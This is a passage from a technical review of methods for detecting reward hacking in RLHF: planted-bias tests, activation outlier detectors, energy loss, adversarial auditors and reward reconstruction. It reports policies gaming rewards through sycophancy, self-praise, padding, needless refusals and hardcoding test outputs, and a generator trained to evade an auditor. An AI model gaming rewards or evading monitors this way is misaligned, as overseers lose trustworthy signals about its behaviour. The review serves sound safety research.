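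### When both judges have the same bias

A second judge reveals only the errors it doesn't share with the first. For example, two reward models trained on separate halves of HH-RLHF's harmless data would probably both give high scores to refusals, so a policy that refused to discuss chinchillas would get high scores from both. Language models used as judges share many biases, including preferences for length and formatting, and *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) warns that policies may learn to exploit such biases when these judges supply the reward.

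Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) encountered this problem in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*. They trained policies to write stories, and the rewards came from language models that read two stories and named the better one. Some of these judges reasoned before answering, and others gave only a verdict. The gold judge was a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained to predict which of two Reddit stories got more votes. Its labels were used to train the smaller judges, which were also Qwen3 models.

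The judges that reasoned were more accurate on fixed pairs at every size. Yet the verdict-only judges produced policies with a higher peak gold score in seven of eight matched comparisons. Those policies also lost an average of only 60 Elo points from the peak to the last checkpoint, compared with 130 for policies trained with the judges that reasoned. Taken at face value, this is another case in which the reward model with higher accuracy on a fixed set was not the better one.

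But the gold judge was also a verdict-only Qwen3 model, so it may have shared more tendencies with the verdict-only judges. Raychev and colleagues used a different, much larger Qwen3 model to compare the best policies on 80 prompts. It picked the verdict-only side 42 times, or 52.5%, with a 95% interval from 42% to 63%. That result is consistent with either a modest real advantage or none. Because the second judge came from the same model family, even a clear win would not have ruled out shared tendencies.

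The gold judge also gave high scores to stories with an obvious defect. In one of the verdict-only runs, 94% of the stories from the best checkpoint began with the same line. A judge that sees two stories at a time can't detect that hundreds of others start the same way. Counting repeated phrases across prompts would catch this without a second judge, and tracking outliers in the reward model's activations over training might too.

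The best protection is a second judge from a different model family, trained on different data, whose verdicts people have checked on responses from late in the run. Even these precautions don't guarantee that the second judge is independent of the first. Researchers can know for certain which bias a policy is exploiting only if they planted that bias themselves.

### CHERRL: planted biases

In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) built a test environment called CHERRL for this purpose. The reward comes from a language model, Qwen3.5-27B, which scores each response against a rubric (a written list of criteria). They did not train this judge on human preference pairs for the experiment, so the results apply only indirectly to the reward models discussed so far.

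A second copy of the judge looks for one planted feature, and the policy's reward is:

proxy reward = clean score + 0.5 × b

where b is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if it isn't. The four planted biases reward particular words (lexical bias), a particular structure (format), phrases of blessing (tone), and praise of the response by itself (self-praise). The team trained Qwen3-4B with each bias on two datasets: VerInstruct, which tests instruction following, and HealthBench, which has medical questions. Six of the eight runs produced reward hacking. The policy never took up the tone bias on VerInstruct or the format bias on HealthBench, perhaps because those features are rare there.

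Wang and colleagues dated the start of hacking by tracking the average gap between proxy and clean scores, and the share of high-scoring responses that contained the feature. They defined the start as the first step where both measures passed a threshold. They tried 12 combinations of thresholds, used the most common result as the reference date and reported the full range. Because the bonus is always 0.5, an average gap of 0.10 means that 20% of responses earned it. The rule therefore dates the spread of the planted feature, whether or not the clean score has fallen by then.

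| Dataset | Planted bias | Odds ratio | Reference onset, with range | Agent's estimate |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 (478–492) | 482 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 (460–466) | 454 |
| VerInstruct | Format | 0.86 | 301 (301–443) | 383 |
| HealthBench | Lexical | 0.91 | 91 (91–95) | 86 |
| HealthBench | Tone | 1.02 | 68 (68–79) | 75 |
| VerInstruct | Lexical | 1.09 | 116 (115–161) | 132 |

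The last column gives the dates estimated by a detection agent that read only the training logs.

Wang and colleagues use "discoverability" to mean the time a policy takes to find a bias. They explain it by the odds ratio, which compares how common the biased feature is in good and bad responses during the first 60 steps. If the ratio is above 1, the feature is more common in good responses and ordinary training reinforces it by accident, while below 1 the policy has to find it despite that training. The runs broadly follow this pattern, but there are only six, and the one with the highest ratio was the third to start exploiting its bias. If the explanation is right, a policy may first exploit the biases most closely tied to quality, such as length.

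Exploitability is how fast the behaviour spreads once the policy has found it. In five runs, the feature became much more common within 100 steps. The format bias on VerInstruct spread more slowly, taking about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% of high-scoring responses, whether the bonus was 0.3, 0.5 or 1. When simply asked to produce each feature, the untrained model managed the format 66% of the time and the others at least 95% of the time. A plausible explanation for the slow spread is that the format is harder to produce, but this rests on a single slow run.

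CHERRL also shows how a popular benchmark can miss known hacking. These are the scores of the models trained on VerInstruct:

| Model | IFBench (instruction following) | Arena-Hard (judged by a language model) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Before training | 31.7 | 10.3 |
| Trained without a planted bias | 33.3 | 8.5 |
| Lexical bias | 27.3 | 9.5 |
| Self-praise bias | 23.7 | 10.5 |
| Format bias | 27.3 | 7.0 |

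The model that learned to praise itself lost 8 points on instruction following but scored highest on Arena-Hard. Wang and colleagues suggest that its habits matched the preferences of the benchmark's judge. A researcher choosing a model by Arena-Hard alone would have picked the most damaged one in the table.

On HealthBench, the model with a lexical bias scored 44.4 and the model with a tone bias scored 43.2. The score was 42.8 before training and 47.4 after training without a planted bias. Under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, neither biased model would count as hacked on this measure, because both scored slightly higher than before training. The planted biases still seem to have prevented most of the improvement achieved without them.

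### Dating the onset from training logs

The detection agent is a language model, Qwen3.5-plus in the best version, with tools for reading and analysing logs. It has access to each step's prompts, responses, rubrics and proxy scores, but not the clean scores or the planted bias. It compares early responses with late ones, picks out a feature the policy may have learned to exploit, measures how common it is and narrows down when it began to rise sharply. On the VerInstruct run with the lexical bias, for example, it reported wordy responses that kept repeating "empower".

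Its estimates were off by 20 steps on average. Four of the six fell inside the reference range, and the other two missed it by 5 and 6 steps. Most of the total error came from the format run, where the behaviour spread so gradually that the reference range covers 142 steps.

Wang and colleagues compared the agent with Claude Code, a general coding assistant, given the same logs. Claude Code's average error was 33 steps when it ran on the same Qwen model, so the agent's specialised procedure and tools seem to help. With Anthropic's models, the average was between 45 and 70 steps. Simpler monitors that read the policy's reasoning and answers one step at a time found nothing in three of the six runs. They received only three examples from each of 16 steps, and a habit such as ending with a polite phrase looks harmless unless it is known to appear in nearly every response.

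This comparison can't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm on a healthy run, because all six runs contained hacking. The agent also read each log after training had finished. Knowing what the final responses looked like makes it much easier to find where a behavior began, but a developer trying to stop a run in time would not have seen those responses.

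## Detectors that look for outliers in a model's activations

The methods described so far rely on a policy's responses and their scores. Researchers can also examine a network's activations, the numbers it computes on the way from text to output. If hacked responses produce unusual activations, a developer could flag them without using a second judge or guessing in advance what the hack looks like. Two detectors of this kind come from overlapping teams with the same first author, Yuchun Miao. One uses the activations of InfoRM, a specially trained reward model, and the other uses those of the policy.

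### How InfoRM compresses a response

A standard reward model computes its score from a long vector of activations. Its training does little to keep that vector free of details that don't affect quality, such as the topic of the question. InfoRM adds a narrow stage, called an information bottleneck, between the language model and the score. The aim is to maximise:

I(S; Y) − β I(X; S | Y)

Here X is the text, Y is the human choice, S is the compressed vector and I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Maximising I(S; Y) favours a vector that predicts the choice. Subtracting β I(X; S | Y) penalises any other information the vector retains about the text, and β sets the weight of this penalty.

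Mutual information is hard to calculate for text, so Miao and colleagues train InfoRM on an approximation. The language model reads a prompt and a response, and an extra layer outputs a mean and a variance for each of the 128 or 256 entries in a latent vector. InfoRM samples each entry from a normal distribution with that mean and variance, and a small network converts the vector into a score. The training loss is the usual Bradley-Terry loss plus β times the KL divergence of those distributions from a standard normal distribution.

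Each number in the latent vector therefore adds a penalty to the loss, unless it has mean 0 and variance 1 for every response, in which case it is pure noise. If its mean is 2 and its variance 0.25 for some response, the KL divergence is (2² + 0.25 − 1 − ln 0.25) / 2, or 2.32, which adds 0.23 to the loss when β is 0.1. Training favours encoding a feature only if better predictions of human choices reduce the loss by more than the penalty increases it.

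Miao and colleagues describe this as filtering out irrelevant information, with length as their main example. But if length predicts people's choices in the preference data, it is relevant by this formula, and training can favor keeping it. The bottleneck should help most when length is redundant because the vector already encodes the detail that annotators liked. It did help in practice, as Llama2-7B policies trained with InfoRM wrote much shorter answers than those trained with a standard reward model.

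### The Cluster Separation Index

To look for hacking, the researchers ran responses from the reference model and from a trained policy through InfoRM, then plotted the latent vectors in two dimensions. Most of the responses that GPT-4 had labelled as hacked lay well away from the reference model's responses, while the policy's other responses overlapped with the reference model's. The method also works on policies that weren't trained with InfoRM. In the clearest examples, the policy was trained with a standard reward model, and the researchers used InfoRM only to inspect the results.

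The 2024 paper, *InfoRM*, turned the map into a number called the Cluster Separation Index (CSI). An algorithm groups the policy's latent vectors into clusters and finds the centre of each one. The index then uses the straight-line distance dᵢ from each centre to the nearest response from the reference model:

CSI = Σ |Cᵢ| dᵢ

|Cᵢ| is the number of responses in cluster i. For example, 150 responses at a distance of 0.2 and 50 responses at a distance of 4 give an index of 30 + 200, or 230. This index produced the jump between training steps 600 and 700 mentioned earlier. The paper proposes stopping a run when the index changes by more than ten times the average of its previous changes.

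The index is a sum, so testing twice as many responses doubles it, and no particular value counts as high. The published pseudocode also appears to average together all the responses that fit no cluster, so outliers scattered in opposite directions could have a centre close to the reference model's responses and add almost nothing to the index. The researchers acknowledge that the index reacts with some delay and requires generating responses to a set of test prompts.

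The same paper doesn't show whether CSI rises when the gold score falls, though its simulated runs were a good chance to check. Those runs used a gold reward model, and the standard reward model's policy clearly overoptimised in them. But the published CSI curves come from runs on real preference data, which have no gold score.

### The Mahalanobis outlier test

The 2025 paper replaces the index with a statistical test. Miao and colleagues take the latent vectors of the reference model's responses and calculate their mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each number varies and which numbers vary together. For a new response with latent vector s, the squared Mahalanobis distance is:

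d² = (s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ)

This distance gives more weight to departures in directions where the reference responses hardly vary. Suppose each latent vector has two numbers, x and y, which are uncorrelated, with mean zero and variances 4 and 1. The formula becomes x²/4 + y²/1.

If the reference vectors follow a normal distribution, d² follows a chi-squared distribution with as many degrees of freedom as there are dimensions. The p-value is the chance that a reference response would lie at least this far out. In two dimensions it is simply e^(−d²/2):

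| Latent vector | Plain distance | Squared Mahalanobis distance | p-value | Flagged at 0.01? |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| (2, 3) | 3.6 | 4/4 + 9/1 = 10 | 0.007 | Yes |
| (4, 1) | 4.1 | 16/4 + 1/1 = 5 | 0.08 | No |

The point (4, 1) is farther from the centre than (2, 3) in Euclidean distance, but it lies in a direction in which reference responses vary widely. The point (2, 3) is three standard deviations from the centre in a direction in which they vary little.

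The Mahalanobis Outlier Probability (MOP) is the share of a policy's responses with a p-value below 0.01. If 120 of 1,000 responses fall below that threshold, the MOP is 12%. The reference model's MOP should be about 1% if the assumptions hold. A p-value of 0.007 means that 0.7% of reference responses would be at least as unusual, not that the response has a 99.3% chance of being hacked.

In 128 dimensions, reference responses have an average squared distance of 128, and the cut-off for a p-value of 0.01 is about 168. A response exceeds the cut-off if it is only 15% farther out than a typical one in every direction. If it is typical in all directions but one, it has to be about 6.4 standard deviations out in that one. The test should therefore be good at catching broad changes, such as a collapse into one generic refusal, and poor at catching a policy that has learned a single small trick.

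Two steps that Miao and colleagues describe only in footnotes also affect the results. They first apply an extra mapping to the latent vectors that makes hacked responses stand out more, so the figures for 128 dimensions may not carry over exactly. They also discard reference responses far from the centre. This makes the rest look more like a normal distribution, but it also shrinks the estimated spread, so the test may flag more than 1% of the reference model's ordinary output. A developer can check the real rate by running the test on reference responses not used to estimate μ and Σ, though estimating a covariance matrix this large already takes many responses.

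### Results on four language models

Miao and colleagues tested policies built from Llama2-7B, Llama3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, using prompts from 15 datasets, including PKU-SafeRLHF, both halves of HH-RLHF, and sets of factual and common-sense questions. For every model and dataset, the responses that GPT-4 labelled as hacked had larger Mahalanobis distances than the policy's other responses. When a policy was trained against a standard reward model, its MOP stayed low at first and then rose sharply. They plotted this rise for all four models on three datasets and for Llama2-7B on all 15.

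The datasets supply different prompts, but the policies seem to be the same throughout, so the 60 combinations of model and dataset are evidence about only a handful of training runs. Miao and colleagues present the results as plots, without precision, recall or AUROC. The plots show a clear difference between the two groups of responses, but not how many hacks the 0.01 cut-off misses or how many ordinary responses it flags.

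The MOP rises when outliers appear on the maps, but this is almost guaranteed because both are based on the same latent vectors. Better evidence comes from using the MOP to decide when to stop training. With GPT-4 as the judge, a Llama2-7B policy stopped this way beat both one trained to the end on the same standard reward model and one trained with a KL penalty, on two sets of prompts.

How well these detectors work depends on how they measure distance. For Llama2-7B on AlpacaFarm prompts, Mahalanobis distance separated hacked responses from the rest. With Euclidean distance the two groups overlapped heavily, and with cosine distance (based on the angle between vectors) nearly all the distances were close to zero.

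The choice of reward model matters even more. When the researchers mapped the same kind of responses using a standard reward model's activations, the points were more scattered, and many outliers were not hacked responses. The 2024 paper reports the same result. This is probably because a standard reward model's vector still encodes things like topic, so a good answer to an unusual question can be an outlier. InfoRM's training also pulls its latent vectors towards a normal distribution, which the chi-squared test assumes. Miao and colleagues conclude that the MOP works only with InfoRM. A developer with a standard reward model would have to train InfoRM as well to use the MOP.

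#### The harmless half of HH-RLHF

Training policies on InfoRM did not eliminate reward hacking. On prompts from the helpful half of HH-RLHF, the policies' win rates, as judged by GPT-4, stayed high throughout training. On prompts from the harmless half, win rates fell somewhat in the later stages, and some responses moved away from the cluster of the reference model's responses.

Some responses can therefore score well on InfoRM even though InfoRM's own latent vectors mark them as unusual. The network that turns a latent vector into a score has little training data for such vectors, but it still produces a number. Miao and colleagues tried to fix this by subtracting the distance from the reward:

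R(x) = r(x) − γ D(x)

Here D is the Mahalanobis distance (the square root of d²) and γ sets the strength of the penalty. When γ was at least 0.1, the MOP stayed low on the harmless half. Because the policy was trained directly to reduce the distance that the MOP measures, a low MOP is weak evidence that it stopped hacking, and win rates are more informative.

### Energy loss in the policy

The other detector needs no special reward model. Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF*, a paper presented at the machine learning conference ICML, measure how much the policy's own activations shrink as they pass through a layer:

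ΔE = ‖h_in‖₁ − ‖h_out‖₁

Here h_in and h_out are the vectors entering and leaving the layer, and ‖h‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries, which they call its energy. If (3, −4, 1) enters the layer and (2, −2, 1) leaves it, the energies are 8 and 5, so the energy loss is 3. They average this loss over all the tokens in a response.

In experiments with Llama2-7B, Llama3-8B, Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B, energy loss in the final layer rose gradually during reinforcement learning on both dialogue and summarisation, mostly because the energy of the output vector fell. The policy's normal responses generally had a higher energy loss than the reference model's responses, and its hacked responses had a higher loss still. Earlier layers sometimes showed a similar pattern, but it varied more between models and datasets.

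#### What the theorem can explain

The paper offers a theorem to explain the link with hacking. If X is the prompt and Y is the response, it states that:

I(X; Y) ≤ E[(ΔE + α)²] / (2σ²) + log √(2πσ²)

Here E[...] is an average, α is the layer's average output energy minus its average input energy, and σ is a positive constant. The left side measures how much the response depends on the prompt. The researchers argue that as long as ΔE is below −α, raising ΔE lowers the upper limit on this dependence, so responses can become less relevant. Above −α the limit rises again, and they leave the effect in that range as an open question.

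However, −α is the average energy loss, so E[(ΔE + α)²] is the variance of the energy loss. If training raised the loss of every response by 10, the limit would not change. Hacked responses also tend to have unusually high energy loss, which puts them in the range where the argument doesn't apply. The inequality also can't hold in general, because mutual information is never negative, yet the right side is −0.88 when the variance and σ² are both 0.01.

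Another theorem replaces the variance with the average squared energy of the output vector, which does fall during training. But the proof substitutes a larger quantity for the variance, so it has the same weakness.

#### Evidence from experiments

The experiments support the link with relevance better than the theorems do. The researchers measured relevance using perplexity, which is lower when a model finds a text easier to predict:

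dependence on the prompt = [PPL(y) − PPL(y|x)] / PPL(y)

A response with a perplexity of 20 without the prompt and 5 with it has a dependence of 0.75. A stock refusal that is easy to predict for any prompt might have perplexities of 6 and 5, for a dependence of 0.17. In the three models tested, responses with very high energy loss depended less on their prompts.

This fits the refusal to discuss chinchillas, which would have worked equally well as a reply to almost any prompt. It also suggests a limit, because a flattering answer or an invented source can be closely tied to the prompt, and there is no obvious reason why such a response should raise energy loss.

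The researchers then subtracted from the reward a multiple of the difference in energy loss between the policy and the reference model. Two human experts compared the resulting Llama3-8B policy with one trained under a KL penalty. On AlpacaFarm prompts, they preferred the energy-loss policy in 49% of cases and the KL-penalty policy in 19%. GPT-4's preferences were similar, at 51% and 20%. Limiting energy loss seems to produce better responses, but these comparisons don't measure how accurately high energy loss identifies a hacked response.

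### How GPT-4 decided what was hacked

The plots for both detectors depend on labels for individual responses. For dialogue, GPT-4 marked a response as hacked if it strayed far from the question, refused a harmless request out of caution, or repeated itself at length. One response marked this way lists some odd Christmas traditions, as the user asked, then adds a long string of good wishes. Another explains which soil suits a cactus, then gives instructions for moving a succulent outdoors.

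These are real faults, but GPT-4 saw neither the proxy reward nor the reference model's answer, and confirming a reward hack takes both.

The labels also favour an outlier detector. Rambling, irrelevant and needlessly cautious responses are unusual almost by definition, at least for a reference model that normally answers the question. GPT-4's list omits confident falsehoods, flattery and decorative formatting, so a response with one of these faults counts as normal in the plots. If it lies close to the reference model's responses, the detector misses a hack but looks more accurate.

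The labels for summaries are more circular because they come from another detector, InfoRM. In the energy-loss study, Miao and colleagues used InfoRM because they found it hard to write instructions that let GPT-4 identify hacked summaries precisely. The summaries that InfoRM marked as outliers had high energy loss, so the two detectors agree. This agreement is informative because one detector uses the reward model and the other uses the policy, but both could be responding to any large change in the policy's writing. Two experts checked 200 cases from each task and mostly agreed with the labels, but they judged the cases by the same descriptions of hacking.

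### Hacking, or any departure from the reference model?

Training is supposed to change a policy's responses, so a detector that flags every change is useless. The best evidence that these detectors don't do so is that some policies improved without becoming outliers. In the 2024 paper, for example, a policy trained with InfoRM beat the reference model by 57% to 16% on prompts from the helpful half of HH-RLHF, while most of its responses stayed within the reference model's cluster.

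The distance penalty provides another test. If outliers were often improvements, penalising them should make a policy worse. Miao and colleagues trained policies with InfoRM and the distance penalty, then had GPT-4 compare them with policies trained with InfoRM and either no penalty or a KL penalty. The table gives the distance-penalty policy's wins and losses, with ties left out:

| Base model | No penalty, helpful | No penalty, harmless | KL penalty, helpful | KL penalty, harmless |
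|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama2-7B | 28.2% / 24.2% | 39.2% / 16.3% | 57.0% / 13.0% | 30.0% / 24.2% |
| Llama3-8B | 25.8% / 20.8% | 43.6% / 17.9% | 62.4% / 16.8% | 32.0% / 26.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 31.5% / 19.4% | 42.0% / 20.3% | 50.7% / 15.9% | 33.3% / 27.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.5% / 28.1% | 34.8% / 19.6% | 51.2% / 17.0% | 31.6% / 27.5% |

The distance penalty clearly helped on harmless prompts, where some hacking remained. It made less difference on helpful prompts, where little hacking remained, but it did no harm there. The KL penalty was nearly as good on harmless prompts but much worse on helpful ones, presumably because it also blocked useful changes. Distance in InfoRM's latent space therefore seems to separate good changes from bad ones better than KL divergence does. However, GPT-4 both made these judgements and labelled the hacking, so any systematic error it makes would affect both.

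Theory also gives a reason to expect some good responses among the outliers. Miao and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, subtracting the distance from a response's score is equivalent to using the lowest score that is reasonably consistent with the preference data. On this account, a large distance means that the data provide little evidence about how good the response is, so it may be terrible or better than anything in the data.

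The proof assumes that the score is a linear function of the latent vector and that the preference data contain responses like the reference model's. Neither assumption fits the experiments well. InfoRM computes its score with a small nonlinear network. The reference models were trained on ShareGPT, a collection of users' conversations with ChatGPT, while the preference pairs came from HH-RLHF, whose responses were mostly written by Anthropic's early models. So a response can resemble the reference model's but be quite unlike anything in InfoRM's training data.

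Researchers could help settle the question by running excellent answers from experts or a much stronger model through InfoRM and counting how many it flags. If it flagged 30% of them, a rising MOP could mean that a policy was getting better. Neither paper describes such a test. The policies in these experiments all started from models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and trained for a single pass through the prompts, so they had limited room to improve in ways the reference model couldn't match. A policy that learned to solve much harder problems might produce many harmless outliers.

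The same researchers designed both detectors, chose the labels and ran these experiments. The most useful replication would come from another team and take its labels from a source other than GPT-4's list of faults, such as planted biases or a gold reward model. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) trains a classifier on reward-model activations from examples of genuine and exploitative responses, instead of treating distance from the reference model as the warning sign.

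## Detectors trained on examples, and rewards reconstructed from behaviour

An outlier detector has no examples of hacking to learn from, so it flags any response that differs enough from the reference model's, including improvements. A classifier trained on hacked and clean responses might tell hacks from improvements, but preference datasets don't mark which responses are hacks. Two methods from 2026 deal with this. Adversarial Reward Auditing (ARA) generates its own hacked examples. IR³ needs a few hundred labelled ones, but it works without access to the reward model. All five researchers who developed ARA also worked on IR³, so neither set of results is an independent check on the other.

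### How ARA gets its examples

The detector in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* is a small neural network called the auditor. It takes as input the activations from which a frozen reward model computes its score, and estimates the probability that the response is genuine. The researchers assume that a hack and a good answer can get the same score but produce different activations.

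The clean examples are the chosen responses in preference pairs. The hacked examples come from another language model, which starts as a copy of the reference model and is trained to score highly while evading the auditor. The auditor keeps training on this generator's newest responses and on a store of older ones that it once misclassified.

Some of the generator's responses may simply be good, so a selection score picks out the likely hacks:

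excess reward, G = [r(generated) − r(chosen)] / [r(chosen) − r(rejected)]

selection score = (1 − C) × G

C measures how closely the generated response's activations align with the direction from the rejected response to the chosen one. Suppose the chosen response scores 3, the rejected one 1 and the generated one 6. The excess is (6 − 3)/(3 − 1) = 1.5. If C is 0.2, the selection score is 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2, and the response is a strong candidate for a hack because its extra reward seems to come from something other than the difference between the chosen and rejected responses. If C is 0.9, the selection score is only 0.1 × 1.5 = 0.15, and the response looks like more of what the annotator preferred.

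This removes the need for hacking labels, but it assumes that the difference between chosen and rejected responses reflects quality. Annotators for HH-RLHF somewhat favoured responses that agreed with the user, so a flattering answer could align well with the chosen-minus-rejected direction and not be selected as a hack. The method could also wrongly select a real improvement if the preference pairs contained no improvements of that kind.

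The excess is also unstable when the reward model barely separates a pair. With a rejected score of 2.9 instead of 1, the same generated response has an excess of 30. If the reward model orders the pair wrongly, as often happens with HH-RLHF, the excess changes sign. An implementation has to exclude such pairs or cap their excess.

### Using the auditor during training

Once the auditor is trained, the researchers freeze it and use it to reduce the policy's reward:

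gated reward = r × A^γ

A is the auditor's probability that the response is genuine, and γ sets how severely the reward is reduced. With γ at 2, a hack that scores 6 with an A of 0.2 keeps a reward of 0.24. A genuine answer that scores 3 with an A of 0.8 keeps 1.92, so the policy now gains more from the genuine answer.

Multiplying the reward to penalize flagged responses makes sense only if rewards can't be negative. A flagged response's raw score of −2 would rise to −0.08, which rewards the policy for getting flagged. The zero point of a Bradley-Terry score is arbitrary, so a developer who copies this method has to set it deliberately.

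The team tested three kinds of hacking. For sycophancy, the reward model was trained on HH-RLHF, and the test was whether the policy kept a correct answer when the user disagreed. For length, they compared the number of tokens with ROUGE-L, a measure of overlap with a reference text. For code gaming, the policy could see the test cases and could hardcode the expected outputs instead of solving the problem. GPT-4 classified the solutions, and hidden tests measured how many problems the policy really solved. The results below are for Llama-2-7B:

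| | Before training | Standard PPO | PPO with KL penalty | InfoRM | ARA |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Sycophancy | 36.2% | 72.4% | 58.3% | 47.2% | 38.4% |
| Helpfulness | 41.3 | 76.8 | 68.2 | 62.1 | 77.2 |
| Length in tokens | 148 | 347 | 268 | 208 | 162 |
| ROUGE-L | 21.4 | 23.1 | 22.8 | 23.2 | 24.1 |
| Code gaming | 4.2% | 61.3% | 48.5% | 39.8% | 19.6% |
| Problems solved | 28.5% | 34.2% | 31.8% | 33.1% | 35.8% |

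With Llama-3.1-8B, the sycophancy rate was 34.1% before training, 67.6% after standard training and 36.4% with the auditor. In both models, ARA removed nearly all of the increase in sycophancy. It was less effective against code gaming, which remained more than four times as common as before training.

The training curves show that a quality measure can start to fall long after hacking begins. Under standard training, sycophancy began to rise at around step 1,500, but factual accuracy as judged by GPT-4 didn't start to fall until about step 4,000. For code, performance on the hidden tests fell first, starting at around step 1,000, some 500 steps before the gaming rate rose. Either something other than gaming caused this early decline, or GPT-4 missed the first hacks.

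### How well the auditor detects hacks

The most direct test used 500 genuine responses and 500 known hacks, all with high proxy rewards. The reward model's average scores were nearly the same for both groups, at 0.91 for the genuine responses and 0.89 for the hacks. GPT-4 rated how likely each response was to be genuine, using only the text, and its ratings averaged 0.78 and 0.34 respectively. The auditor's scores averaged 0.82 and 0.19.

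Matching the two groups on proxy reward was a good choice, because the auditor must then be using something besides the score. But the groups also differ in who wrote them. The genuine responses came from the preference dataset, and in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's early models wrote most of those. If the hacks came from a newly trained Llama policy, a classifier that only recognised which model wrote a response would do well. A fairer test would include good responses from the policy that produced the hacks.

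Even with a gap of 0.63, most of the auditor's flags could be wrong. If its outputs were all close to 0 or 1, it would catch 81% of hacks and wrongly flag 18% of genuine responses, for an AUROC of about 0.82. In a training run where 5% of responses are hacks, only about 19% of its flags would then be correct. The researchers report similar AUROCs of 0.82 for sycophancy, 0.79 for length and 0.84 for code gaming.

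They also report error rates of 4% to 9%. A detector that missed at most 9% of hacks and wrongly flagged at most 9% of clean cases would have an AUROC of at least 0.91 × 0.91, or about 0.83, so these error rates can't describe the same test as the AUROCs for sycophancy and length.

### Transfer between kinds of hacking

A developer can't train a separate auditor for every hack that might appear, so it matters whether an auditor trained on one kind catches others. Each cell below gives the auditor's AUROC on the new task, followed by the amount of hacking when a policy was trained with that auditor:

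| Auditor trained on | Sycophancy | Length | Code gaming |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Sycophancy | 0.82 / 38.4% | 0.77 / 178 tokens | 0.58 / 48.2% |
| Length | 0.75 / 42.1% | 0.79 / 162 tokens | 0.55 / 51.6% |
| Code gaming | 0.62 / 54.8% | 0.59 / 246 tokens | 0.84 / 19.6% |
| No auditor | 72.4% | 347 tokens | 61.3% |

Detection transfers well between sycophancy and length padding, but hardly at all between either of these and code gaming. When the researchers mapped the reward model's activations, sycophantic and padded responses fell in almost the same region, while gamed code formed its own cluster. This may be because sycophantic answers also tend to be long, in which case both detectors may partly detect length. Testing them on hacks and clean responses of equal length would show whether they do.

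The poor transfer to code is also mildly reassuring, because it suggests that the auditor had not just learned to recognise model-written text. If it had, it should have flagged gamed code too, though the change from conversation to code could also explain the poor transfer.

Hacking transferred between tasks more readily than detection did. Training a model to exploit only the coding task raised its sycophancy from 36.2% to 58.7%, and training on the sycophancy task raised code gaming from 4.2% to 28.3%. A policy can therefore learn a kind of hacking that its auditor was never trained to detect.

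### Reducing hacking without detecting it

The same table shows why a fall in hacking is weak evidence that an auditor can detect it. On length, the auditor trained on code gaming did little better than guessing (AUROC 0.59), yet using it cut responses from 347 tokens to 246, further than the KL penalty did. In an ablation with Llama-3.1-8B, an auditor with an AUROC of 0.58 reduced sycophancy from 67.6% to 49.2%, nearly 60% of the full auditor's reduction.

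The gate itself may explain much of this. If a useless auditor gives every response a probability of 0.5 and γ is 2, every reward shrinks to a quarter of its size. This has the same effect as quadrupling the KL penalty, unless the training code rescales the rewards. The policy then drifts less and hacks less, even though the auditor has detected nothing. Shuffling the auditor's outputs among the responses would measure this effect, because it would keep the average reduction but remove the information about individual responses.

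Detection does seem to account for the rest. When the researchers weakened the auditor's training, accuracy and mitigation fell together:

| Auditor, with Llama-3.1-8B | Average AUROC | Sycophancy | Length in tokens | Code gaming |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Full training | 0.82 | 36.4% | 157 | 18.4% |
| Without the loss that groups similar cases | 0.76 | 40.6% | 181 | 26.2% |
| Frozen encoder only | 0.70 | 47.8% | 238 | 42.6% |

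Code gaming was the most sensitive to the auditor's accuracy, so it offers the best evidence that the auditor was finding real hacks. But accuracy and hacking did not always change together. Training against a generator that tried harder to evade left the average AUROC at 0.82 but lowered sycophancy to 34.9%, and helpfulness fell from 78.6 to 73.9. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) found more generally that a monitor's accuracy measured before training poorly predicts how well it works as a training penalty.

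### IR³: working back from behaviour to reward

This kind of auditor needs access to the reward model's internals. *IR³* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) instead starts from how training changed the policy's responses. It uses inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from behaviour. *Learning from Failures* (2025) had already applied that approach to models trained with RLHF. *IR³* adds a way to split the inferred reward into features and look for the ones responsible for hacking.

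The researchers collect responses to the same prompts from the model before and after preference training. For each prompt, a new reward network receives one response from the trained model and four from the earlier one, and learns to pick out the trained model's response:

P(response i is from the trained model) = e^R(i) / Σ e^R(j)

Here R is the network's score, and the sum covers all five responses. If the trained model's response scores 2 and the others score 0, the network gives that response a probability of 7.39 / (7.39 + 4), or 65%, compared with 20% for guessing.

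A network that did this perfectly would score each response as log[π_after(y|x) / π_before(y|x)], plus a constant for each prompt. A response that training made three times as likely would score 1.1 points above one whose probability didn't change. If training also reached the best trade-off between reward and the KL penalty, that log ratio would equal the original reward divided by β, plus another constant for each prompt. The method can therefore recover differences in reward between responses to the same prompt, but not the reward's original zero point or scale.

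The network learns everything that changed during training, whatever caused it. If instability in PPO made a policy collapse, for example, the collapse would appear in the reconstructed reward as if the reward model had rewarded it. A flaw that the policy never exploited does not appear. This is an advantage for detecting hacks over rewriting tests, which find sensitivities whether or not any policy uses them.

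Beigi and colleagues tested the reconstruction by training policies on five known reward models and trying to recover each one. The rank correlation between the reconstructed and original rewards ranged from 0.81 to 0.89, and the two ordered 84% to 88% of pairs the same way. New policies trained on the reconstructed rewards behaved much like the original policies, winning 46% to 49% of comparisons against them with GPT-4 as the judge. The method needs many responses, since with UltraFeedback-style rewards the correlation fell from 0.89 with 50,000 contrastive pairs to 0.79 with 5,000.

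### From a reconstructed reward to hacking features

The next step applies a sparse autoencoder to the reward network's last layer of activations. The network's score is a weighted sum of those activations, so it also splits into a sum of contributions from individual features:

R ≈ Σ ωᵢ fᵢ + constant

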